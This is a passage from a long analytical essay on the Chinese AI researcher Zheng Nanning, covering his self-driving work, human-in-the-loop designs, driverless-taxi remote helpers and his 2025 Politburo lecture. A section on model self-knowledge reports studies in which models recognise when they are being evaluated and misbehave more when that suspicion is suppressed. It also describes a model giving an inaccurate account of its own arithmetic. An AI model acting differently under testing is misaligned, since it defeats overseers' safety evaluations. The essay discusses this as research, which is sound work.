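| Rain and snow | 87.1% | 47.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their model is about as precise as the earlier method in typical scenes and more robust in challenging ones. The table supports this for rain and snow, where the earlier method failed badly, but not for night or difficult light, where the earlier method was clearly better. Averaged over the six rows, the new network leads 94.3% to 90.0%, but without rain and snow it trails 95.7% to 98.5%. Even at its 87.1% precision, about one detected line in eight was wrong. The table also gives no figures for missed lines, and a method can achieve high precision by reporting few lines.

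The clearest gain was speed. The new network processed about 90 images a second, compared with 16 to 35 for the earlier method. At 100 km/h, a car travels 0.3 metres between images at 90 images a second and 1.7 metres at 16. Some of the gain comes from running the network on a graphics processor, which does many calculations at once.

For steering, the group built a simulator with a road, a model of the car and a controller that imitated a human driver. They used it to evaluate the method and generate more driving data. Simulation is a sensible way to try risky manoeuvres, but some of the available training data came from a program imitating a person. Ten hours of recordings and a simulator can show that a design works in principle, but they provide very little evidence about rare accidents, which take millions of kilometres of driving to measure.

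*Cognitive map-based model*, a conference paper from the same year with Zheng again as last author, developed the design further. It aimed for driving skills comparable to a human driver's and argued that a car needs a memory of its earlier driving to acquire them. It also argued that such a memory is hard to fit into either end-to-end learning or the fusion of data from many sensors. This assessment was reasonable in 2017, but the goal was far beyond what the February experiments had tested.

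Chen and colleagues cite the survey and present their car as an application of human-computer hybrid intelligence because it learns from human drivers. By this standard, almost every self-driving system of the time was hybrid. People teach the network before the journey begins but have no fixed part in the driving itself, so the network belongs with the survey's cognitive-computing form.

### Passing control between driver and car

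The survey's other proposal for driving does keep a human driver. Zheng and his co-authors judged that fully automated driving still faced hard problems, and they proposed shared driving, in which the machine and the driver pass control to each other. The car might steer on an open highway and return control to the driver at confusing roadworks. The confidence scheme from the medical examples also applies here, with the driver in place of the doctor.

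But a driver may have only two seconds to respond, while a doctor can take an hour over a scan. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second. Someone who has been reading messages may need five seconds or more to look up, understand the scene and act, by which time the car has gone 140 metres. In the camera example above, distance estimates were unreliable at 40 metres, which the car would cover in less than a second and a half. The system would therefore have to predict well in advance that it would be unable to interpret the scene.

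A crash in China in March 2025 shows the problem. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, using a system that required the driver to stay attentive. According to Xiaomi, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took control, but within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three people. The system handed over to the driver, as a human-in-the-loop design requires, but too late for the driver to do much.

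Regulators have responded by limiting where cars may drive themselves with a person as backup. A **Level 3** car drives itself under set conditions, and the person must take over when asked, which is close to the survey's shared driving. In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models for particular roads in Chongqing and Beijing, with top speeds of 50 and 80 km/h. Mercedes-Benz has offered a similar system in California and Nevada, for traffic moving at up to about 64 km/h. Low speeds give the driver more time to take over, but they also make the system much less useful.

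### Driverless taxis and their remote helpers

**Level 4** cars need no driver within a defined area. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and had added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of 2025. Baidu received permits for paid rides without anyone at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and in the autumn of 2025 it reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week.

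The survey's judgement on full automation was correct in 2017. It still holds for a car that could drive anywhere in any weather, since driverless services stay within areas that the companies have mapped and tested, but it no longer holds for ordinary city trips inside those areas. Progress there came from removing the driver, while shared driving has remained slow and restricted.

People are still involved, however. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unclear road closure, it can send a question to a remote helper. The helper sees the camera images and might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path. The car does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

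This is much closer to Zheng's loop than shared driving is, and it needs little human time overall. It also resembles the network of Chen and colleagues, which accepted an instruction from outside and worked out the steering itself. The crucial difference from the Xiaomi case is that a taxi that needs help can usually slow down or stop while it waits. A helper's 30-second response therefore only causes a delay, but a driver who took that long to react would be no help.

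The arrangement depends on few cars needing help at once. If each answer takes a minute, 70 helpers can handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. If a power cut switched off the traffic lights in one city, and 1,000 cars there each needed help at about five junctions an hour, they would send 5,000 requests an hour, more than the whole staff could answer.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across the city and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, adding to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights that day, but that some had first sent requests for confirmation, which piled up. Zheng's scheme and the worked example of the 1,000 scans both treat each doubtful case separately, but doubts that share a cause arrive together, and the person resolving them cannot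 keep up.

Remote help also fails when a car's software misjudges a situation without registering any uncertainty. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb as designed, without waiting for advice, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended the company's driverless permit that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

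The chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* describes its subject as an "ultimate trustworthy" approach to AI. Driverless taxis support that description only in part. Their remote helpers mostly get stopped cars moving again. The car has to stop for a child on its own because no helper could respond fast enough, and a company that removes the driver has to show that the car is safe without one.

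## 2016–2024: what Zheng said about self-awareness, large models and risk

In interviews and talks, Zheng has usually described the future of AI as three unsolved problems. Machines have to learn without a teacher, perceive and understand the world as people do, and acquire self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own situation and behaviour. Lu and Ma reported this list in September 2016 in *AI tech learning to learn in Xi'an*, and according to ChinaTalk he was still using it in 2021. The later date depends on an anonymous account, and ChinaTalk doesn't name the occasion. If it is right, Zheng kept his list after OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had shown that a language model could learn simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

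### Learning and perceiving

Zheng told Lu and Ma that much human learning is "a logical reasoning process" in which people use what they already know to master something new, and that no AI system of the time could do this. Earlier knowledge can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For instance, if a learner has to find the right rule among 1,024 candidates and each example rules out half of those left, it needs ten examples. If it already knows enough to dismiss all but eight candidates, it needs three.

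To meet this challenge, a machine would have to learn without people supplying the right answers, and carry what it learned in one task over to the next. Language models do the first during their initial training on text and the second only in part. They can apply the broad knowledge they gain in training to a new task, but what a model works out in one conversation normally doesn't carry over to the next. They also gained their abilities by predicting text, which differs from the logical process Zheng had in mind.

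On the second challenge, Zheng said that if machines could perceive and understand the world as people do, this would prove that the "chronic problems of planning and reasoning" in AI can be solved. This makes sense if understanding a scene includes working out what may happen in it, though most people would treat perception as the easier part, with reasoning to follow. A program can perceive a glass near the edge of a table well enough to outline it, but a person also expects the glass to fall if a child pulls the tablecloth, and moves it.

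ChinaTalk thinks AI is well on the way here, and points to systems that can pick out any object in any scene. Those systems are good evidence that AI can outline the glass, but much weaker evidence that it can expect the glass to fall. Since 2016, progress has also come in the opposite order from the one Zheng's remark suggests. Language models became good at planning and reasoning in text while robots still struggled with untidy kitchens. This doesn't refute Zheng, who said only that success in perception would be sufficient, but it shows that a machine can make a lot of progress in reasoning before it perceives much.

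### Self-awareness, emotion and reflection

Zheng called the third challenge the toughest. It contains several abilities, which would need quite different things from a machine.

Self-awareness, in a modest sense, requires a machine to represent itself as one of the things in its world. Such a robot would know that the object blocking its camera is its own arm. Reflection requires the machine to examine what it has done and change course, for example when it notices that it has tried the same failed repair three times. Emotion is the least clear of the three. It could mean recognising anger in a voice, having something like fear that changes the machine's priorities, or actually feeling afraid, and it is unclear from the interview which is meant.

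Zheng presents all this as an open-ended goal. He spoke of the challenge of enabling machines to have these abilities, and called the search for them a fascinating exploration for scientists and philosophers. He gave no date, and his phrase "decades or even longer" was about the second challenge. Nor did he call the third impossible, whereas in 2017 he and his co-authors had claimed a limit, writing that machines cannot completely replace people. He also tied the third challenge to "human-like intelligence", which may be more than general AI. A machine could conceivably solve problems across the human range without having emotions, and he didn't say whether he would count that as success.

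Zheng probably never treated the third challenge as a practical research task. In their 2018 review, he, Wu Fei and colleagues wrote that deep learning depends too much on labelled data, makes poor use of logic and prior knowledge, adapts badly to changing surroundings, is open to attack and gives results that are hard to explain. The first three criticisms restate Zheng's first two challenges. The review recommends funding 19 areas over the next five years, including the scientific understanding of memory, natural language and open environments, but none of the 19 is machine self-awareness or emotion.

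Zheng also left self-awareness, which he had called the hardest problem when speaking to reporters, out of the abstract of an article he wrote a year later under his own name. Xi'an Jiaotong University's database dates the three-page article, *人工智能新时代* ("The new era of artificial intelligence"), to March 2019. The abstract gives the goal of AI as machines that learn, think and understand like human beings, and the core of the research as the cognitive computing of sights and sounds. It also includes common sense about the physical and social world as part of intuitive reasoning.

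### Language models and the 2023 talk

The 2018 review is also the best guide to what Zheng's circle expected from machines that use language. Wu Fei and colleagues wanted research on how people understand language, how to acquire knowledge of the world and of grammar, and how to process language using that knowledge. They also proposed a new theoretical framework as a basis for computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Developers would build systems that followed principles of human conversation, such as cooperation and politeness, and use the theory to predict the systems' chances of success without engineering trials.

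In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was which. GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of character, was taken for the human 73% of the time. OpenAI had built it with a very large network and a great deal of text, without the theory of dialogue that the review asked for. Few people in 2018 expected scale to do so much, but the review suggests that Zheng and his colleagues had no special foresight about language models and that their instinct was to look for a theory first.

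Zheng gave his talk "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence" in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when most of the field was talking about chatbots. According to ChinaTalk, the talk covered machine perception, robustness and coordination between people and AI. Zheng had worked on these subjects before, and in 2016 he had said it was a tough task to make machines understand and depict natural behaviour. The new subject was embodiment, which concerns machines that move.

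In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) write that many AI scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe regard language models as the most promising path to general AI, while China has a broader vision of how to reach it. Zheng's talk title fits the Chinese side of that contrast, but a title alone is weak evidence of his views.

No source for Zheng's views before April 2025 quotes him on ChatGPT or any later language model, so there is no basis for saying that in these years he saw language models as either a step to general AI or a dead end. ChinaTalk, not Zheng, says these models have "arguably" met his first challenge. His first clear statement on them comes in a 2025 paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University, in which he and four colleagues give them a key role in speeding up embodied intelligence.

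### Risk, hype and the double-edged sword

Zheng's remarks on risk are consistent and rather general. In 2016 he called AI research a double-edged sword and asked people to watch for its negative effects on society and the "profound ethical issues" it raises. His closing sentence perhaps sums up his position best: "We need the AI that helps human beings rather than taking their place."

In the same interview, Zheng expressed a hope that is hard to square with this. Lu and Ma quote him as saying that the human cortex has a physical limit on its capacity, and that linking intelligent machines to human brains would enhance people and also allow the machines "to be inspired". Such a machine wouldn't take a person's place, because it would be joined to one, but control would become harder to define. Someone who supervises a separate program can disagree with its output and switch it off, whereas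 a person whose thoughts come partly from the program may not notice anything to disagree with. Zheng called for complete human control a few sentences later but didn't discuss this problem.

The 2018 review is also somewhat at odds with Zheng's wish for AI that helps people. Wu Fei and colleagues cite an article in *Science* for the view that human behaviour has become the bottleneck in manufacturing, and they look forward to steel and chemical plants that run without human intervention. They add that intelligent manufacturing doesn't simply mean machines replacing people, and their funding list includes decisions that people and machines make together. The passages on factories probably owe more to the co-authors from process-control laboratories than to Zheng, but he put his name to a paper that presents people partly as an obstacle.

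ChinaTalk also reports three undated remarks by Zheng. He noted that people have used technology to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for humanity". He called for contributions from the humanities, philosophy and law. He also asked scientists not to buy into hype and unrealistic projects, or to belittle real advances by moving the goalposts.

His call to involve other disciplines is sensible, because several of the questions his own designs leave open aren't technical. Engineers can measure how often a car requests help too late, but a court has to decide who pays after a crash. Philosophers are needed to help settle which decisions a hospital may leave to a program, and to examine his earlier argument that people are the final judges of a machine's results. He doesn't say in this remark what lawyers or philosophers should conclude.

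The warning about hype and goalposts can also be applied to Zheng, who does fairly well by it. He kept the same three challenges for about five years, which lets other people check them. His 2017 claim about machines "no matter how intelligent" is more open to criticism, since no advance could ever count against it. ChinaTalk also reports that he wanted China to pursue basic research and applications together, "grabbing with both hands", and worried that pressure to publish left researchers feeling "like ants on a hot wok" and made their projects less ambitious.

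Zheng said very little about AI escaping control or causing a catastrophe. In the 2017 survey, he and his co-authors proposed the human-in-the-loop design partly as a way to keep AI from getting out of control. He also told China Daily that powerful systems must stay under human control. In neither case did he describe how control might be lost. The closest he came to discussing a catastrophe was his remark about disasters, which concerned what people have done with earlier technologies. In his known statements from 2016 to 2024, he didn't describe a machine that resists correction, pursues aims of its own or threatens humanity's survival, or estimate the probability of any of these.

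ChinaTalk has suggested that Xi Jinping's chosen AI experts seem more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton than like Yann LeCun. Bengio and Hinton, pioneers of deep learning, have warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, dismisses such fears. On the evidence, Zheng fits neither camp. He worries about misuse, ethics and the displacement of people, as many engineers do. He may hold stronger views in private, or have voiced them in Chinese talks that nobody has reported, but the "double-edged sword" remark is too little evidence for comparing him to Hinton.

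### What today's models know about themselves

Researchers have recently begun to test something close to Zheng's third challenge, though their question is narrower than whether machines are conscious. Lin Zuoquan, a professor at Peking University, explains in *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness", 2025) that people usually define consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, mental activity and surroundings, together with subjective experience, such as what a lemon's sourness is like to the person tasting it. An experiment can check whether a model's report about itself is accurate, but it can't check whether the model experiences anything, even if the report is accurate.

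The simplest test is whether a model can describe its own habits. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) further trained models on examples of risky choices that were not labelled as risky. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model trained to write insecure code also described its code as insecure, though neither set of training examples included such descriptions.

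In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's self-knowledge comes only from its training examples. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same records. If self-knowledge came only from the records, the two should have done equally well. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it had some access to itself that an observer lacked. It had this advantage only on simple tasks.

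Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can notice changes to their own internal activity. A concept such as loudness has a characteristic pattern of activity in a model, which researchers can find by comparing the model's activity on text with and without the concept. Lindsey added such a pattern to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models during an unrelated conversation and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The added pattern pushes a model to talk about loudness anyway, so it proves little if the model mentions loudness and then concludes that this was the thought. An answer was convincing when the model immediately said it noticed something, before it had mentioned the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength, and it almost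 never claimed to notice something when Lindsey had added nothing.

A model can sometimes report on its own states but usually fails to, and it can also give a confident account that is wrong. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. It had evidently learned to explain addition from what people write about it.

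This is a problem for Zheng's human-in-the-loop design, because its confidence score is a limited form of reflection. A system that knew itself better would hand over to a human more reliably, so progress on the third challenge should help with human control.

But self-awareness also includes awareness of one's situation, and there the effect is the opposite. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Their score was the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

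An invented example shows what this does to safety testing. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of cases that it believes are real and in 0.5% of those it believes are tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The tests will then show misbehaviour in

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

of cases, when the true rate is close to 5% if the agent seldom mistakes real work for a test. If the agent learns to recognise 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.6%, and the agent looks safer although nothing about its conduct in the world has improved.

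Something similar has happened in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card, its report on the model's safety tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large panel of experts under Bengio, says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

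Zheng was probably wrong about the order of difficulty, at least for the parts of self-awareness that researchers can measure. Rudimentary versions appeared in ordinary language models, largely as a by-product of training for other things, while robots were still far from understanding the world as a person does. He may well have been right about emotion, though none of these experiments tests it. The results come mostly from models of 2024 and 2025, and the systems of late 2026 are considerably more capable. In the 2016 interview, Zheng treated reflection and human control as separate subjects, moving from one to the other with a "however". The two are connected when a machine can tell that people are checking it, a problem he did not address in his published remarks up to 2024.

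## April 2025: the lecture to the Politburo

Zheng lectured to the Politburo on the afternoon of 25 April 2025, at a study session on strengthening the development and supervision of AI. According to the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), the Politburo also met that day to discuss the economy, a few weeks after the United States announced its "reciprocal" tariffs. Study sessions usually fall on the day of a regular meeting.

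### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor as general secretary of the Party, began the Politburo's collective study sessions in December 2002. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, describes the standard format. Politburo members and other senior officials sit around an oval table in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, with the general secretary at one end and the lecturer facing him. The schedule allows about 80 minutes for the lecture, 30 for questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks. According to a 2013 article on the news site Huanqiu, *解密中南海讲师* ("Inside the Zhongnanhai lectures"), the audience usually numbers 50 or 60, and each listener has a large-print copy of the lecture.

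Politburo members can propose lecture topics from their own policy areas, and central Party bodies can also submit topics. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, thinks Xi probably has the final say, and notes that he chairs many of the bodies that submit topics. The Central Policy Research Office manages the topics and the content of the lectures. IDE-JETRO, a Japanese institute that studies developing economies, reported in 2014 that lecturers usually had three or four months to prepare. It said a typical lecture covered a field's history and present state, then its problems and proposed remedies. The research office and the Party's General Office settled the final text.

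Lecturers' recollections suggest that little of a Politburo lecture may be one person's opinion. Zhou Yezhong, a law professor at Wuhan University, gave the first lecture in 2002 after two weeks' notice. Rival teams in Beijing were drafting the same lecture, and the Ministry of Justice told him to finish his own version using the best parts of theirs. At least a dozen senior officials and experts attended his trial runs. He told the press that the lecture was a product of collective wisdom. Xu Yong, a political scientist who lectured in 2006, said that his task was to explain the subject, not to promote his own views.

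Even a full text of Zheng's lecture would be imperfect evidence of what he believes, because it would show only what he was willing to say and the Party offices would allow.

Some lecturers have believed they influenced policy. Zhang Li, who ran a research centre at the Ministry of Education, thought his August 2006 lecture on schools had done so. The government later increased subsidies for poor rural students. But Gore thinks the sessions have become more of a political performance under Xi. Scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, while Xi's first term included 35 speakers who weren't scholars. Xi also tends to give long formal speeches, and Gore doubts a guest can really lecture when Xi is the authority in the room on the guest's subject.

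A translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) says that the Politburo always invites an expert, but Gore's list includes several sessions at which the members studied and talked among themselves. The leadership could therefore have discussed AI without a professor, and its choice to hear one is a small sign that it wanted technical explanation.

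### What the official summary contains

The public record of the lecture is Xinhua's report, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* reprints in full in Chinese and English. The report's only sentence on Zheng states that he "gave a presentation on this topic and put forward work recommendations". Xinhua would probably have used this wording whatever Zheng said, since Hart lists both phrases as usual for these lectures and Xinhua's 2018 report has almost the same sentence about Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo's earlier lecture on AI.

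Nobody has published Zheng's text, slides or recommendations. The Party sometimes releases a general secretary's full speech years later. Xi's remarks at a session on Marxist economics in November 2015, for example, appeared in August 2020. A fuller version of Xi's 2025 remarks may therefore come out, but that would be his speech and not Zheng's.

In the summary, Xi calls AI a strategic technology and claims a leap in China's overall strength. He then admits weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies. CSET's translation omits this admission and goes straight to the need to face the gaps, so its readers don't learn what the gaps are.

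His first remedy is more basic research and a concentrated national effort on high-end chips and basic software, to build a system of hardware and software that is "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). He lists China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a large market. He wants companies to lead in turning research into products, with the state helping through tax, procurement, intellectual property rules and access to facilities. The state would also provide AI education at every stage of schooling.

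Xi then says AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. He asks officials to speed up work on laws, regulations, standards for applications and ethical rules, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. He says AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He ends with international cooperation, including help for poorer countries and a global framework for governing AI.

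The word "controllable" means something different in each of the two phrases. In the passage on chips, as the editor of DigiChina's *Forum* explains, the point is to avoid troublesome foreign dependence. A chip could meet that standard and still run a program that nobody can stop. Only the passage on risk comes near the human control that Zheng asked for in 2016, and it doesn't specify who would control the AI or how.

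Neither general AI nor superintelligence appears in the summary. Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out in the same forum that generative AI, language models, reasoning models and agents are also missing, although they were the main developments of the preceding years.

### What changed after 2018

Much of the summary repeats the October 2018 summary, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in full. At that session Xi had already asked for breakthroughs in "theories, methods, tools and systems", for core technologies in China's own hands, and for research guided by demand. He had also used the phrase "secure, reliable, and controllable", another translation of the same three Chinese words.

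In 2025 the emphasis on applications moved into the headline. The passage on risk grew from a few sentences inside a paragraph about people's livelihoods to a paragraph of its own, and the paragraph on international cooperation was new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, write in DigiChina's forum that the Chinese leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. They also trace the new systems to ethics guidelines from 2021 and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan, which contain similar mechanisms.

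The 2018 summary mentions "human-machine cooperation" twice, once as a feature of the new AI and once as part of an intelligent economy. This phrase, the closest official one to Zheng's idea of hybrid-augmented intelligence, doesn't appear in the summary of the 2025 session, at which he spoke.

### What the choice of Zheng might show

ChinaTalk takes the choice as a sign of concern about risk, and so compares Xi's AI experts to Bengio and Hinton more than to LeCun. Besides the two lecturers, it cites Andrew Yao, a computer scientist prominent in international talks on AI safety, whom Xi has praised highly in a letter.

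The evidence about the lecturers is thin. Gao co-wrote his paper on the security risks of general AI in 2021, so it can't have been a reason for inviting him in 2018. Zheng's remarks on risk before April 2025 were brief and general. If Party staff had wanted a lecture on catastrophic risk, they could have invited Yao or Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the lead author of a report on AI safety as a global public good. Xue had already lectured at three sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019. The new passage on warning systems and emergency response is closer to Xue's field than to Zheng's.

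On technical questions, Zheng is closer to LeCun. LeCun has long argued that learning from text won't produce human-level intelligence, and that machines need a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions. Zheng also started from perception, and the cognitive map in his group's driving research was meant to include likely events as well as positions. In a later paper, he and his colleagues doubt that training on a fixed dataset is enough and express interest in world models.

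This doesn't mean Zheng doubts that AI is dangerous. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun helped to develop the same kind of neural network and still disagree about the risk, so a researcher's technical opinions are a poor guide to how worried he is. LeCun's doubts about language models help explain why they don't alarm him. Zheng could have reasoned the same way, but he hasn't said so, and he has asked for complete human control, which is a stronger demand than LeCun usually makes. Zheng's record doesn't support calling him China's LeCun, and it doesn't support the comparison with Hinton either.

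An industrial explanation for choosing Zheng fits his career better. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* introduces him as the founder of a national self-driving vehicle contest. People in the field have nicknamed it the "Whampoa Military Academy" of Chinese autonomous driving, after the school that trained many of the country's generals in the 1920s. He also headed the advisory group for a state research programme, launched in 2008, on computer processing of sights and sounds. Toner, citing Concordia AI, calls him an old-school machine learning researcher from outside the areas that were booming in 2025. She thinks the choice suggests that the Politburo had no special interest in those areas, at least publicly.

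ChinaTalk's description of Zheng also supports the industrial explanation, matching his work on vision, robots and teaching with the state's priorities in surveillance, manufacturing and talent. So does the choice of speakers at other Politburo sessions in 2025, where law professors spoke on public security and internet governance, and the director of a Party research centre spoke on religion. By that standard, an engineer with a long record in applied AI is an ordinary choice, and his views on risk aren't needed to explain it.

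Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) attributes the session to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had impressed the world that winter, and expects a wave of government support and some wasteful local spending. Sinocism calls the meeting bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for Huawei. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, sees the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls.

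ChinaTalk adds that if officials began preparing in January, just after DeepSeek's releases, a three-month preparation would have finished in April. That is possible, but preparation has taken anywhere from two weeks to half a year, so the date is weak evidence of what prompted the session.

Gore's account suggests that the speaker may hardly matter, because the session is mainly a way to broadcast policy. The Center for Strategic Translation, which explains Party terms for English readers, likewise holds that topics are chosen to signal priorities to officials across the country, not simply to educate the Politburo. Events after the AI session fit this view well. Leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong quickly held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions, according to Lingua Sinica. In May, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) listed the summary as required reading for staff and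 students. Its optional reading included an article in which the scientist Gao Wen explained Xi's statements on AI, although in a Politburo lecture the scientist is supposed to explain the subject to the leaders.

Broadcasting can still have consequences. For example, Hart notes that official guidance on blockchain from June 2021 cited Xi's speech at a study session in October 2019. AI was also part of a wider push on technology. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026), about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

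### Xi's remarks beside Zheng's work

If Zheng's lecture shaped what Xi said, the summary should contain something that Zheng had already argued and officials had not. The table compares the summary's main passages with Zheng's earlier work and with earlier official language.

| Passage in Xi's 2025 remarks | Closest match in Zheng's earlier work | Earlier official language |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools | 2018 review with colleagues, asking for new theory | Nearly the same words in the 2018 summary |
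| Focus on applications | Self-driving cars; wish to pursue basic and applied research together | Research "guided by demand and driven by the market" (2018) |
| Safe, reliable and controllable AI | Complete human control (2016); human-in-the-loop design (2017) | The same three words in the 2018 summary |
| Laws and ethical rules | Call for help from law, philosophy and the humanities | Research on legal, ethical and social issues (2018) |
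| AI education at every stage | His university's AI degree and teaching programme | Training of talent (2018) |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None known | Ethics guidelines (2021); emergency plan (February 2025) |
| Self-reliance in chips and basic software | None known | Core technologies in China's own hands (2018) |
| AI as an international public good | None known | Not in the 2018 summary |

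Zheng and Xi both want basic research and applications to advance together, both want more AI teaching, and both insist on control. Zheng held his position on control before the 2017 plan, so his agreement with the leadership is probably sincere, but this isn't evidence that the leadership got the idea from him. By 2025 "safe, reliable and controllable" was a standard phrase. It also appeared in an essay on national security, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

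A calculation with invented numbers shows why a stock phrase proves so little. Suppose there is an even chance that the lecturer influenced the speech. If officials would use "safe, reliable and controllable" in 95% of speeches without his influence and in 98% with it, finding the phrase multiplies the odds of influence by

0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03

which changes almost nothing. A phrase typical of Zheng, such as "human-in-the-loop", might appear in 2% of speeches without his influence and 30% with it. Finding that would multiply the odds by 15. Its absence multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, and lowers the chance of influence from 50% to about 42%.

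Xinhua's summary contains none of Zheng's typical phrases, such as hybrid intelligence, intuitive reasoning, causal models and embodied intelligence. This is only weak evidence that he didn't shape the speech, because Xinhua compressed the session into a few paragraphs and his recommendations may have gone into documents that aren't public. If one of them did reach Xi's remarks, it was most likely about education, since Zheng leads national work on AI teaching. But the Ministry of Education had been promoting AI courses since 2018 and didn't need him to suggest them.

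Xi's passages on monitoring, chips and the international public good have no known source in Zheng's work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum that he thinks Xi took the public-good language from a 2024 statement by scientists at an AI safety meeting in Venice. ChinaTalk also finds some influence plausible, but points out that the scientists called AI *safety* a public good, while Xi was describing AI itself. The scientists wanted protection from a shared danger, and Xi was mostly offering other countries the benefits of the technology.

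### What the leaders believe

Singer also called the risk passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to that time, and expected regulation to follow soon. He is probably right about the wording, but Xi gives no examples of the "unprecedented risks", which could refer to lost jobs, political content online, dependence on American chips or machines escaping control. Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered the dangers of the most advanced systems.

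His silence about general AI is just as hard to interpret. In DigiChina's forum, Kristy Loke concludes that China expects to win by adopting AI rather than by racing to general AI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks officials would tacitly support general AI if it were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party now aims for both adoption and general AI, with the state building computing centres and funding research while companies pursue breakthroughs.

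These analysts partly disagree about the meaning of the "new national system" (新型举国体制), which Xi praises in his opening paragraph. Under this system, the state organises resources for important technologies. Loke takes it to mean a measured role for government, with the market delivering the breakthroughs. Jamestown argues that anyone who thinks the Party is indifferent to general AI has misunderstood how the system works. The summary is compatible with both readings, and Zheng's presence doesn't show which is right.

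The state's spending and rules are better evidence. In July 2024 the Party called for a system to supervise AI safety. Nine months later, after Zheng's lecture, ChinaTalk judged that the call had produced nothing of substance.

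## 2025–2026: embodied intelligence as a route to general AI

On 10 July 2025, eleven weeks after the lecture, Zheng and four colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University submitted *具身智能发展趋势与展望* ("Embodied Intelligence: Development Trends and Prospects") to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal Strategic Study of CAE. The paper appeared in the second issue of 2026. Zheng is its first and corresponding author, so it is better evidence of his views than the hundreds of papers that list him as last author.

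The paper ends with advice to the state. An Academy project on strategy for generative AI and embodied intelligence funded the work, and the project's number, 2024-XZ-14, suggests that it began before Zheng's unpublished lecture to the Politburo. Zheng may therefore have given some of the same advice in the lecture. But the paper came after Xi's remarks, so where it agrees with them, Zheng may be following Xi.

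### One errand in four parts

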